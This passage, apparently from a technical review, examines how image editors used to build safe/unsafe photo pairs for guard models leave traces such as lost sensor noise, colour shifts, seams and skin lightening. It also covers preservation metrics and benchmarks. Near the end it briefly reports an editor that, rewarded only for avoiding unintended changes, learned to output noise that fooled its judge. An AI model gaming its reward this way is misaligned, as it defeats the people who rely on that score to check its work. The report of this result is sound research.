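The derivation assumes that squared error dominates the training, that the decoder approximates the conditional mean, and that the code contains almost no information about the noise. Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is based on observation and is not guaranteed.

Qwen-Image-Edit's decoder can't exactly reproduce the noise in an uncompressed photograph, however the developers trained it, because the code it decodes holds too few bits. For a 1024 by 1024 image, the code consists of about 262,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 4.2 million bits, or 1.3 bits for each pixel value, and these bits have to describe the scene as well. Recording independent noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps would take about 3 bits per value.

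The decoder could still produce the same amount of noise. Developers of current autoencoders usually combine squared error with two other training goals. A perceptual loss compares features that a separate network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. An adversarial loss comes from a network trained to distinguish the two, and it rewards the autoencoder for output that this network classifies as an original, even if that output departs further from the input. A decoder trained this way need not return the average of the photographs that share a code. If its output resembled a random one of them instead, it would have the full variance of real photographs and no power would be missing, so the grain would have the right strength but a different pattern.

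Nebioglu and colleagues argue that some loss persists in newer autoencoders because perceptual losses use features that barely respond to sensor noise, and because the code has only an eighth of the image's width and height. They also prove a second result, which assumes a limit on the information in the code instead of making the assumption about noise. Each finer level of detail has four times as many coefficients as the one before, so the share of its energy that the code can preserve falls by a factor of four per level. The result includes an extra term for detail that the decoder adds, which vanishes only if the decoder minimises squared error. With adversarial training, the result therefore limits how much of the original detail survives, but not the total detail in the output.

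The evidence on whether high-frequency power falls or rises is mixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, also argue that generated regions lack fine variation, partly because a smooth decoder filters out high frequencies. But their theorem assumes this difference between photographed and generated regions, so it doesn't independently support the claim. They also point out that real photographs contain smooth areas, such as plain backgrounds, which a detector can mistake for generated ones. By contrast, *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) reports that reconstructions from several autoencoders had more high-frequency content than the real images, probably because JPEG compression had already removed it from the real ones.

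These findings are compatible. An edit can remove a lot of noise from a lightly processed photograph, but a heavily compressed one has little noise left to remove, so the decoder's texture can add power instead. Either difference between the original and the edit can leak the label.

Image models can lose fine detail even without an autoencoder. Lin and colleagues studied models that generate pixels directly. In images from one of them, DeCo, power fell as spatial frequency rose, with an exponent of 2.59, compared with 2.19 for photographs. Further training with an adversarial loss brought the exponent to 2.24. The same procedure added almost no high-frequency power to the decoded images of two models that generate codes. In those models, the decoder seems to influence the finest detail more than the generator does.

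### How a classifier can learn a difference that people can't see

Noise in a single pixel reveals almost nothing, but a classifier can combine evidence from every pixel in the image. With N independent pixels and normally distributed noise, an estimate of the noise variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/N). For a million pixels this is 0.14%, so a 1% loss of variance is about seven standard errors. If all photographs had the same known noise level, a cut-off halfway between the original and reduced variances would classify 99.98% of images correctly.

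Noise levels vary between photographs with the camera, the light, and any later resizing or compression. Suppose noise variance is normally distributed across photographs, with a standard deviation of 50% of its mean. Ranking unrelated images by their noise would then detect a round trip that removes 1% of the variance with an AUROC of only about 0.506, and one that removes 90% with an AUROC of about 0.96. As with brightness, even a small loss can stand out when you compare the two images of a pair. A classifier that sees one image at a time can partly compensate by using several frequency bands, since a decoder does not weaken them all equally.

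Other factors make the trace harder to learn. Neighbouring pixels in a finished photograph are correlated. If a million of them carry only as much information as 100,000 independent ones, the standard error rises to 0.45% and a 1% loss is only 2.2 standard errors. The classifier also has to separate noise from the texture of the scene. Many image encoders shrink their input first, and going from 1,024 to 336 pixels a side discards about the upper two-thirds of the frequency range. Shrinking does not remove the shifts in tone and colour that the transformer causes, so a guard model that can't detect the fine grain may still recognise an edit.

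### A limit on the accuracy of any detector

Nebioglu and colleagues also relate the difference between real and edited images to the accuracy of the best possible detector. Let P be the distribution of real photographs and Q that of edited images. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of images. If half of the images come from each distribution, the best detector assigns each image to the distribution under which it is more probable. Its accuracy is

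Acc* = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

This is 50% if the distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap. Total variation is hard to calculate for images, so the authors use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for images drawn from P. Pinsker's inequality states that TV² ≤ ½ KL, which gives

Acc* ≤ ½ + √(KL(P‖Q) / 8).

In the noise example with a known noise level, a 1% loss of variance adds about 0.000025 to the divergence for each pixel, and these amounts add up across independent pixels. For 1,000 pixels the divergence is 0.025, so no detector can be right more than 55.6% of the time. For a million pixels the divergence is 25, and the bound on accuracy exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits a detector.

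The divergence also splits into one part for the background and another for the edited region given that background. Pasting the original pixels back around the edit reduces the first part to zero. The total therefore falls, unless the edited region becomes so much easier to recognise against the restored background that it cancels out this reduction. Nebioglu and colleagues found that it did not do so for marked regions covering up to about 80% of the image.

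A lower ceiling doesn't prove that the best detector becomes less accurate, because its accuracy may have been well below the old ceiling. The bound is also useless if the decoder can't produce most real photographs, because Q then gives them a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite. The team's experiments, in which many detectors fell close to chance after the original background was restored, are therefore stronger evidence than the bound.

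In a dataset edited in only one direction, such as that of Helbling and colleagues, an edit detector predicts the safety labels as accurately as it recognises edits.

### How training data shapes the content of an edit

Even an editor that reproduced the grain perfectly could change parts of the scene it was not asked to change. It generates an image that is probable given the source, the instruction and the images it was trained on. People who point knives at others usually have a raised arm and a tense face, while people with newspapers tend to look relaxed. An editor that replaces the knife with a newspaper may therefore also lower the arm, soften the expression or brighten the shop. If it does this whenever it removes a weapon, these changes leak the label too.

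*Causal-Adapter* (2025) attributes such unintended changes to spurious correlations, meaning features that occur together in the data without one causing the other. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) give the example of a hypothetical dataset of faces in which most older people are men and most younger people are women. An editor that learns this pattern may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her look older. A good edit would leave her sex unchanged, since age does not affect it, but may well turn her hair grey, because age does affect hair colour.

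Pan and Bareinboim prove that ordinary images and labels almost never determine how a given image would look if one feature were different. In their example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair, and they ask how likely a young man without grey hair is to have it once he is old.

- If chance decides hair colour separately at each age, the answer is 40%.
- If young people with grey hair always keep it, the answer is 25%, because 20% + 0.25 × 80% also makes 40%.
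- If hair colour depends on some hidden cause that age merely accompanies, making the man older changes nothing and the answer is 0%.

All three explanations predict the same photographs, so collecting more would not help us tell them apart. Knowing that age influences hair colour rules out the third explanation but not the first two.

The proof does not fully cover modern editors, because developers also train them on examples of a source image, an instruction and an edited result. These examples contain information about what an edit should preserve, but many of the results come from other generative models, which can pass on their own unintended changes. For safety edits, the ideal example would be two photographs of the same robbery, one with a knife and one with a newspaper, but nobody can collect such pairs.

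### Three tests of a counterfactual image

Researchers can check whether an editor behaves consistently even without a true second photograph. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) use work on causal reasoning by Judea Pearl and others to derive three tests that a perfect editor would pass. They treat the editor as a function f(x, a, a*), where x is the image, a its current attributes and a* the attributes it should have afterwards.

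**Composition** requires that an edit which changes nothing returns the same image:

f(x, a, a) = x.

If a man in an image already holds a knife, an instruction to have him hold that knife should leave every pixel unchanged. Researchers test this by measuring the distance between the input and the output, often after repeating the edit several times.

**Effectiveness** requires that the image has the requested attributes after the edit:

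A(f(x, a, a*)) = a*,

where A reads the attributes from an image. After an instruction to replace the knife with a newspaper, the man should be holding a newspaper, and attributes that the instruction left alone should keep their values.

**Reversibility** requires that undoing an edit restores the original:

f(f(x, a, a*), a*, a) = x.

One way to test an image editor is to replace a knife with a newspaper, replace the newspaper with the knife, and check whether the result matches the original photograph. This test is fair only if the edited image contains enough information to reconstruct the original. Once the knife is gone, nothing in the picture may show whether its handle was black or brown, so even a very good editor can fail.

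To show how correlated training data affects these tests, Monteiro and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits and trained generative models to change the digit or its colour. When colour was independent of the digit in the training data, changing the digit with one model produced an average colour error of 1.5 percentage points. When each digit had its own narrow range of colours, the error rose to 14.2 points. The model still produced the right digit about 95% of the time, so a test of the digit alone would have missed the colour error. The error fell to 3.1 points when 1% of the training digits had random colours and the team resampled the data to make digit and colour independent. By analogy, an editing model may need training images of people lunging with harmless objects before it can remove a knife without changing the posture.

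An editor can also do well on some of the tests without being useful. Monteiro and colleagues and *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) both point out that an editor that always returns its input has perfect composition and reversibility. On the coloured digits, this editor produced the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A model for editing faces showed a similar trade-off. When it retained all the information it extracted from the source image, it preserved the photograph well but added or removed smiles less reliably, with an F1 score of 0.85. Retaining only part of that information raised the score to 0.93 but made the error after an empty edit almost six times as large.

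Effectiveness is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the model used to identify the attributes may itself rely on shortcuts. A classifier trained on the original digits with random colours recognised 99.2% of test digits, compared with 90.7% for one trained on images where each digit nearly always had the same colour. Helbling and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the attributes by asking it questions about the edited images.

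Current editors don't satisfy composition, because they alter an image even when the instruction is to change nothing. In their study of drift, Wang and colleagues found that ten rounds of empty edits on photographs reduced structural similarity (1 means identical) to 0.70–0.81 for FLUX.2 and 0.43–0.46 for Qwen Image 2.0. Ten rounds of cycle edits, which test reversibility, reduced it to 0.62–0.67 and 0.39–0.42, so empty edits alone produced most of the loss seen with cycle edits. Safety pairs normally need only one round, so their images should differ less than this.

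*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes stricter versions of the composition test. One of them compares a series of single edits with one edit that makes all the changes. For example, replacing a knife and then removing a mask should give the same picture as doing both at once.

### Which changes an edit licenses

Changing only the knife's pixels would also be a mistake. The knife may cast a shadow on the counter and be reflected in the glass of a display case. If the shadow and reflection remain after the newspaper replaces the knife, they won't match the new object, and a classifier could learn to detect the mismatch.

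Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, therefore distinguish the target of an edit from its causal support, which is everything that the edit licenses to change. Their example is a lamp. An instruction to replace it also permits limited changes to its shadow and reflection, but not to a face, a caption or a distant object. They define the permitted region as

A = M ∪ H,

where M covers the target and H is a halo around it for shadows, reflections and local lighting. Everything outside A has to stay the same, and the system can also protect particular faces or pieces of text near it. In these terms, the missing shadow of the knife is a licensed change and a new face for the shopkeeper is an off-target one.

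To enforce the boundary, the system pastes the edited pixels into the source image and keeps the original pixels everywhere else. This is necessary because the editor also changes pixels outside the intended region. Across 1,053 test edits from MagicBrush, a dataset with edit regions drawn by people, the area outside these regions had a PSNR of only 12.1 decibels after a single call to Qwen-Image-Edit, a typical error of about 63 brightness steps. For a subset of 160 edits at the editor's preferred resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the PSNR was 22.3 decibels, or about 20 steps. Both errors are well above the 7 steps of a FLUX.1 round trip, although the images and the autoencoder differ. Part of the error may come from slight shifts of the whole scene, which are hard to see but move every edge.

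Pasting makes the area outside the edited region identical to the source, but the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. Jiang and colleagues tested 90 edits with a face or text close to the edited region. When software drew the region, simple pasting altered a protected face or text in 48% of cases. ConserveEdit, which checks each protected item separately and shrinks the region if one has changed, reduced this to 2% but made no edit at all in 32% of cases. A boundary can also be too tight. The halo in these experiments was 8 pixels wide on images of 512 by 512 pixels, which is too narrow to include a long shadow or a reflection across the room, so pasting preserves the original shadow or reflection even when it no longer matches the edit.

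The border can become an edit trace. A check for visible seams rejected every image the system had assembled from Qwen-Image-Edit's output, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that such seams are systematic. If only the safe image in each pair has a seam, the seam leaks the label.

Physics determines how shadows and reflections should change, but whether other details should change depends on the question the pair is meant to answer. Suppose an image shows a man with a knife and a terrified shopkeeper, and an edit replaces the knife with a newspaper. If the edit is meant to show what would have happened without the knife, the shopkeeper's face should change too, because he would probably have looked calm. If it is meant to test whether a guard model reacts to the knife, his face should stay the same. When every edited shopkeeper looks calm, a model that recognises only fear will get these pairs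 right. When he still looks terrified, some reviewers may consider the newspaper image threatening and disagree with its "safe" label.

Pan and Bareinboim's method requires the user to list the features that matter. It guarantees only that these features behave consistently with the known causes, and all others may change freely. For a safety pair, the list would have to include the shopkeeper's expression and state whether it may change. An instruction such as "replace the knife with a rolled newspaper" leaves this unspecified, so the editing model may or may not change the expression.

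## How preservation is measured, and how well current editors do

Researchers who compare editing models call the absence of off-target changes preservation or consistency. They measure it by comparing pixels or image features, or by asking a vision-language model or people. Each method misses some kinds of change, and none tests whether the changes predict a label.

### Pixel error and structural similarity

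The simplest measures subtract one image from the other. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, and PSNR converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

for brightness values from 0 to 255.

Suppose a knife covers 3% of a photograph, and replacing it changes those pixels by 100 brightness steps. A perfect edit, which changes nothing else, has an MSE of 0.03 × 100² = 300 and a PSNR of 23.4 decibels. An editor that leaves the knife in place and brightens every pixel by 10 steps has an MSE of only 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, so it scores better than the perfect edit on both measures.

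Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Banana*, object to whole-image scores because these scores penalise the requested change and damage to the background equally. *I2I-Bench* (2025) adds that pixel-level measures can't show whether an editor carried out a complex instruction.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window x in one image and the matching window y in the other, it combines the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ_xy:

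SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)].

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on this brightness scale, keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. SSIM falls when outlines move or strong textures disappear, but it hardly changes when the whole image gets slightly brighter or darker.

SSIM and PSNR penalize the loss of fine grain only slightly. If a plain wall's only variation is sensor noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps, an edit that removes all the noise still has an SSIM of 0.94 and a PSNR of 42.1 decibels. That PSNR is far above the 31.1 decibels that Black Forest Labs measured for a FLUX.1 round trip. Yet a classifier that combines evidence from a million pixels can detect a much smaller loss of noise.

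### Comparing features instead of pixels

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects. It adds up the differences between their features at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Lower values mean more similar images. LPIPS is closer to human perception than PSNR is, and it responds strongly to blur and to visible changes in texture. Nebioglu and colleagues argued that the features used in perceptual losses for training autoencoders barely respond to sensor noise, and LPIPS shares this weakness.

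Other measures use networks such as DINO, which learn general-purpose features from unlabelled images. Researchers typically compute how similar the two images' features are. This comparison detects when one object has turned into another, and it tolerates a shift of a few pixels that would greatly lower the PSNR. It is also less sensitive to slight changes in colour, tone or surface detail.

### Scoring only what should have stayed the same

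Leaving the edited region out of the calculation partly fixes the problem with whole-image scores. PIE-Bench, which *Consistent-Inversion* (2026) uses, provides a mask of the edited region for each of its 700 images. *I2E* (2026) applies LPIPS only to unedited regions. In the knife example, excluding the edited region would leave the perfect edit with no error, while the editor that brightened the picture would still score 28.1 decibels.

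The score now depends on how much the mask covers. If the mask is too small, the score penalises an editor for correctly removing the knife's shadow, and if it is too large, the score misses a change to the hand that held the knife. In *StableI2I*, Li, Cao and colleagues point out that masks also suit only some tasks, since a change of style has no region that should stay the same.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, also measure preservation inside the edited region, with a different rule for each task. When an instruction changes the colour of an object, they compute SSIM on lightness alone, so that a change of shape lowers the score but the new colour doesn't. When an instruction changes one of a person's features, such as the hair, they compare the other features, such as the face, before and after the edit. Safety pairs need this kind of rule, because an edit that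 removes a knife from a man's hand should leave his face and clothes unchanged.

### What a difference map shows

In principle, subtracting the source from the edited image should show what the editor changed, without anyone drawing a mask. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, tried this in September 2026 with Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. They gave the editors two instructions, one to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi and one to change the scene to daytime. They then resized each result to the source's dimensions and subtracted the two images, in colour and in greyscale.

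Even for the bus, the difference maps showed changes well outside the edited region, because the editors had also slightly changed the viewpoint, the scale of objects, the colours, the reflections and the background. For the change to daytime, the sky, road and objects could all change together, so no single region contained the edit. A mask made from either map depends on the chosen threshold and on the images' alignment and exposure.

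The maps show large differences when something shifts slightly, even where the content is the same, and they can miss real artefacts that barely alter the colour values. Suppose a dark window frame with a brightness of 50 meets a wall with a brightness of 200. Moving the frame sideways by one pixel changes the brightness along its edge by 150 steps, although a viewer would notice nothing. Removing the wall's grain changes the brightness by about two steps, which almost any threshold would discard.

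Lee, Jeon and colleagues present this test through example images and report no error rates, so it shows that the problem occurs in three current systems but not how often. Difference maps are still an unreliable way to check a safety pair, because a map can be bright when the editor hasn't changed the content and dark when the edit has left a trace.

### Questions and automatic judges

Vision-language models can check things that pixel measures can't, such as whether a sign still has the same words. One method is to ask them specific questions about the edited image, as Helbling and colleagues did to filter their safety pairs. *CREval* (2026) also uses questions and answers written by a model, and its overall score weights consistency and instruction following equally.

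Ye and colleagues use a more systematic list, which records the name, colour, size, material and shape of the main objects in a scene. They work out which of these attributes each instruction should change, and after the edit a model describes the objects again. The image consistency score is the average share of attributes that stayed correct among the objects the instruction did not target. The score falls if a blue vase turns green, but not if the lighting changes or a new crack appears in the wall, because neither is on the list.

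A vision-language model can also look at both images and rate the edit as a whole. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, give three reasons for caution. These models are poor at spatial reasoning and sometimes report objects that aren't there. They often miss small, local changes. And because they have learned mostly from natural images, they don't reliably spot typical flaws of generated ones, such as an extra finger.

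Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested four vision-language models as judges of edits, asking them either to score each edit or to choose the better of two. The models agreed with people substantially more often when they compared two edits. Judges trained to give scores also tend to give unfamiliar edits similar scores, which hides differences between new editors.

The team therefore trained its own judge, PVC-Judge, to choose which of two edits better preserves the source. The team used seven editors to produce about 180,000 edited images for the training data. For local edits, the team chose the better image of a pair mainly by automatic measures, including SSIM and LPIPS outside the edited region. For edits to the whole image, the team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to choose. This gave about 128,000 training comparisons without human labels.

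To test the judge, experts compared 3,506 pairs of edits across 21 tasks. PVC-Judge agreed with them 81.82% of the time, compared with 76.89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 50% for guessing. That is good enough to rank editors over many images, where random errors largely cancel out, but it is much weaker evidence about a single pair, since the judge disagrees with the experts in almost one comparison out of five. The judge was trained on images from seven of the eight editors in the test, so its accuracy on unfamiliar editors may be lower. It also learned from SSIM and LPIPS, so it may also miss changes that those measures miss.

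In *StableI2I*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Li and colleagues instead describe a system that looks for unintended changes at three levels: the meaning of the content, its alignment with the source, and low-level appearance such as colour and blur. In one of their examples, an editor replaces a building with a large tree but also removes a fence and repaints the rest of the scene. A judge that considers only meaning could report the missing fence and overlook the repainting. The abstract reports strong correlations with human ratings. For safety pairs, the separate appearance check is the most useful, because a recurring colour cast can leak the label even if every object stays the same.

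### What human raters add

Benchmark makers usually check automatic measures against human ratings. Raters don't need a mask or a list of attributes to recognise that a shadow should have moved and a lamp should not have. In a blind comparison, raters don't know which editor made which image, so a preference for a well-known model can't affect the result.

Raters' judgments depend on the question they are asked. When asked which picture is better, they may favor an editor that brightens a dull photograph and smooths the skin of the people in it. Overall preference and preservation can therefore differ widely. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 ranked first among the compared editors on Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, but it ranked second to last for consistency under PVC-Judge.

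People also can't see the faintest edit traces, such as a small loss of sensor noise.

### How well current editors preserve an image

GEditBench v2 is among the broadest comparisons of editors. Jiang, Sun and colleagues collected instructions that real users had posted on sites such as Reddit and X, and matched them with public images. The benchmark has 1,200 examples in 23 tasks, from removing an object to translating text in a picture. GPT-4o judges instruction following and visual quality, and PVC-Judge judges consistency. The team converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A difference of Δ points means that the higher-rated editor should win a comparison with probability

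1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The table gives the March 2026 ratings for nine of the 16 editors.

| Editor | Instruction following (Elo) | Consistency (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 1,007 | 1,070 |
| Step1X-Edit-v1p2 | 909 | 1,067 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,111 | 1,030 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 1,083 | 1,019 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1,095 | 972 |
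| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | 849 | 840 |

Nano Banana Pro had the highest overall rating, followed by ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. GLM-Image matches Nano Banana Pro on consistency, but only Nano Banana Pro also follows instructions well. Jiang, Sun and colleagues describe GLM-Image as caught in an "under-editing" trap, because it preserves so much partly by failing to make the requested change. *Déjà-VAE* (November 2026), a paper on repeated editing, also measures whether edits succeed, because a method that blocks edits would otherwise look stable.

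FLUX.1 Kontext dev, the openly available version of the editor family that Helbling and colleagues used, has the lowest consistency rating of the 16 editors. It is rated 268 points below Nano Banana Pro, so PVC-Judge should choose Nano Banana Pro's result in about 82% of direct comparisons. Someone building safety pairs today could therefore expect fewer visible off-target changes than Helbling and colleagues had. But the ratings only compare editors with one another, so they don't show how much even the best editor changes, or whether its results could pass for unedited photographs.

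EdiVal-Bench, the benchmark of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, measures preservation without asking a vision-language model for a verdict. It contains 572 photographs with three successive instructions each, 1,716 in all. Software locates the objects in every image and keeps track of those that no instruction has touched. The consistency score is

CC = ½ (s_background + average of s_object),

where each s is the similarity of DINO features between the original and the edited image, and the average covers all untouched objects. The background is whatever lies outside the boxes around the objects.

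Averaging can hide a large local change. If an edit should leave ten objects alone but replaces one of them, a poster, with a different poster at a similarity of 0.6, and the other nine objects and the background stay the same, the object average is still 0.96 and the consistency score is 0.98. Changes to people are especially easy to miss, because the system lists their clothes and accessories but not the people themselves, so a new face counts only as a small part of the background.

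Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 editors in 2025. They ranked Seedream 4.0 first for instruction following and consistency combined, followed by Nano Banana, FLUX.1 Kontext max and GPT-Image-1. GPT-Image-1 followed instructions very well but ranked near the bottom for consistency, which matches the later result for its successor.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for the open editors. On EdiVal-Bench, Chen, Zhang and colleagues name consistency as a weakness of Qwen-Image-Edit and instruction following as the weakness of FLUX.1 Kontext dev. On GEditBench v2, however, Qwen-Image-Edit has a consistency rating of 971, which is 131 points above FLUX.1 Kontext dev. The number of edits may explain the difference, since EdiVal-Bench applies three edits in a row and Qwen-Image-Edit deteriorates over repeated edits. The benchmarks also measure consistency differently, and nobody has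 shown which measure better matches human judgments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report 81.3% agreement with human raters, but only for their measure of instruction following.

Qwen-Image-Edit's errors can be easy to see. In examples from *Rethinking Where to Edit*, it changed the tone of a portrait when asked to add something and moved an elephant when asked to remove something else. The paper's method restricts the edit to a region derived from the model's internal features, which improved consistency on EdiVal-Bench.

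Ye and colleagues built HDD-Bench to test editing at high resolution. It has 96 sessions of three instructions each, on images of 11.8 million pixels. Their own system, Agent Banana, had the best consistency. It cuts out the part of the image that needs editing, edits it separately and blends it back in. Its image consistency score was 0.871, so about 13% of the attributes that should have stayed the same were either wrong after editing or misread by the model that described them. Its background SSIM was 0.84 and its background LPIPS was 0.12. The SSIM is well below 1 even though the system is designed to leave most pixels alone, perhaps because the blended patches extend into the area that counts as background.

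Repeated editing makes the differences larger. *ACEdit* (October 2026) applies ten edits in succession and uses a vision-language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the rest of the image is preserved. The base editor scored 3.03 and the paper's improved version 3.85. These scores suggest that fixing a poor edit in a safety pair by editing it again risks further unwanted changes.

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes I2EBench2.0, which has more than 2,000 images, over 6,700 instructions and 16 measures. In *PaintBench*, Xu, Brown and colleagues generate tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as a precise geometric transformation or colour change, so they can score the result pixel by pixel without a judge. A typical safety edit, such as replacing a knife with a newspaper, can't be scored this way because it has many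 correct answers.

The nearest equivalent for photographs is to request an exact copy, which tests composition. *Gemini copies images almost perfectly*, a post on a personal blog, reports an informal test in which several models were told to reproduce an image without changing anything. Nano Banana Pro did best. The author judged the copies by eye, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models preserve fine grain.

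New editors have appeared since the March ratings. In August 2026, IMG.LY's *GenAI Benchmarks*, a comparison by a software vendor, listed Seedream 5.0 Pro, GPT Image 2.5, Qwen Image 3.0, Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3 Image. Seedream 5.0 Pro led with 4.86 out of 5, followed by Qwen Image 3.0 and one version of GPT Image 2.5 with 4.72 each. Nano Banana Pro scored 3.89. These scores appear to measure how well a model keeps a subject recognisable from one image to the next, which is only one part of preservation, since a model could do this and still change the background. They suggest progress since March, but they can't be compared with the consistency ratings in the table.

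### Training an editor to change less

Most editors learn to preserve the rest of an image only indirectly, from examples of good edits. Chen, Huang and colleagues reward preservation directly in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (October 2026). Their method, ARRO, further trains FLUX.1 Kontext dev with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training favours the ones that earn the highest reward.

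For each photograph and instruction, the editor makes 16 attempts. A vision-language model compares each attempt with the source and writes one list of requested changes that are missing and another of visible changes that nobody requested. Descriptions of the same fault may differ in wording, so a language model merges the lists from all 16 attempts into a shared checklist. It also removes any change that the instruction implies. The vision-language model then checks each attempt against the checklist, and every fault it finds lowers the reward by one point. Training handles the two kinds of fault separately, with a weight of 0.7 for unintended changes and 0.3 for missing ones.

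Chen, Huang and colleagues use lists because they consider a single score too unreliable. The same score can mean different things for different images, and it doesn't show whether the editor did too little or too much. They illustrate this with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes, using test images that each contained between 5 and 50 requested colour changes and no others. EditScore, a widely used judge, should have given the same consistency score every time, but its averages ranged from 8.3 to 9.2 out of 10. The lists correctly contained no unintended changes in any condition.

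Models still make mistakes when counting unintended changes that are present. Another test used 20 CLEVR images, which are far simpler than a photograph of a street, with zero to three unintended changes deliberately added to each. The largest pair of models counted correctly in 14 cases and the smallest in eight. Even the largest models reported a total of two unintended changes across the five images that had none.

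The training improved preservation modestly. On 600 examples from four benchmarks, the average absolute pixel difference outside the target object fell 8.4%, from 0.20366 to 0.18659. Software drew the mask around the target, so some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, such as a changed shadow, and some may come from slight shifts of the whole picture.

This reduction was not all due to the lists. When Chen, Huang and colleagues ran the same training with EditScore's ratings as the reward, off-target change still fell by 6.8%. The lists had a clearer advantage in overall quality. On EditScore's own scale, the original editor averaged 5.21 across the four benchmarks, ARRO 5.88, and the editor trained on EditScore's ratings only 3.78. Most of ARRO's improvement came from following instructions better. Its consistency score barely changed, from 8.36 to 8.31, although the pixel measure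 had improved, which is another sign that judges and pixel measures capture different things.

On AnyBench, a benchmark with 18 types of edit, ARRO raised the score for replacing objects from 5.87 to 6.41 but lowered the score for removing them from 5.85 to 5.62. For safety pairs, this training may therefore help more with replacing a weapon than with deleting it.

In one experiment, the team rewarded the editor only for avoiding unintended changes, and it learned to produce images of noise. The vision-language model used as the judge reported no unintended changes in these images, so the editor received the maximum reward. Rewarding the requested changes as well prevented this. But the training still discourages only changes that the judge can describe, so it does not discourage a faint, regular pattern that the judge never reports.

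In a small human check, two master's students in computer science who didn't know how the rewards worked reviewed 60 groups of attempts, with 960 edited images and 565 faults on the final checklists. Both confirmed that 560 of the faults had been merged correctly and that 553 were visible in the images. In 58 of the 60 groups, neither saw an obvious fault that the checklist had missed. The students did not check whether the model had assigned each fault to the right attempts, although the reward depends on those assignments.

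Ten other students compared edits from ARRO with edits from the version trained on EditScore's ratings. ARRO won 61.0% of 600 judgements, lost 23.3% and tied in the rest. The judgements covered only 60 examples, so they are weaker evidence than 600 separate comparisons would be. The students chose the better edit overall rather than the one that preserved more. In a similar comparison, OmniGen2, another editor, won 53.5% and lost 28.7% against the version without this training. Neither comparison tests whether people see less off-target change.

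### Why a good score can hide a complete leak

All of these scores measure the size of off-target changes, usually averaged over many images and often over very different tasks, but a label leak depends on whether the changes are related to the label. Most of the scores also discard the direction of a change, which can vary independently of its size. PSNR squares each difference, and ARRO's pixel measure takes its absolute value, so brightening a wall by five steps counts the same as darkening it by five.

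Suppose editor A randomly makes half of its scenes 10 steps brighter and the other half 10 steps darker, while editor B makes every scene 2 steps brighter. Outside the edited object, A has a PSNR of 28.1 decibels and B has 42.1. For a patch with an average brightness of 100, A's SSIM is about 0.995 and B's is 0.9998. Anyone choosing an editor by these scores would choose B. Most people would also see no difference between B's images and their sources.

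However, if both editors turned unsafe photographs into safe ones, B would leak the label completely to anyone comparing the images in a pair, because the safe image would always be brighter. With A, the safe image would be brighter in only about half of the pairs.

Better preservation can still help, since smaller changes are harder to detect against the natural variation between photographs. But an editor's rank on GEditBench v2 or similarity score on EdiVal-Bench doesn't measure how accurately a classifier could separate its edits from unedited images. That accuracy depends on which changes recur across edits, and the average size of the changes doesn't show this.

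## Changes that editing systems make again and again

An off-target change is most likely to leak the label when an editing system makes it in the same direction in image after image. Editing systems make such repeated changes to people's skin, to framing and colour, and to the size and format of the file. Some companies also add a hidden mark to every image their models produce.

### Lighter skin in edited portraits

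Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, measured how image editing models change a person's appearance when the instruction doesn't ask for it. They used 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands.

They then wrote 20 instructions. Ten give the person an occupation, such as chief executive, housekeeper or athlete, and ten put the person in a vulnerable situation, such as using a wheelchair or receiving free food. None mentions race, skin tone or gender. They ran every instruction on every portrait with three open-weight editors (models that anyone can download and run): FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit-v1p2 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. This produced 84 × 20 × 3 = 5,040 edited portraits.

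Two vision-language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, compared each edited portrait with the original. They scored skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 meaning no change. Skin was lighter in 62% to 71% of the edited portraits, depending on the editing model. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of the edits of White people.

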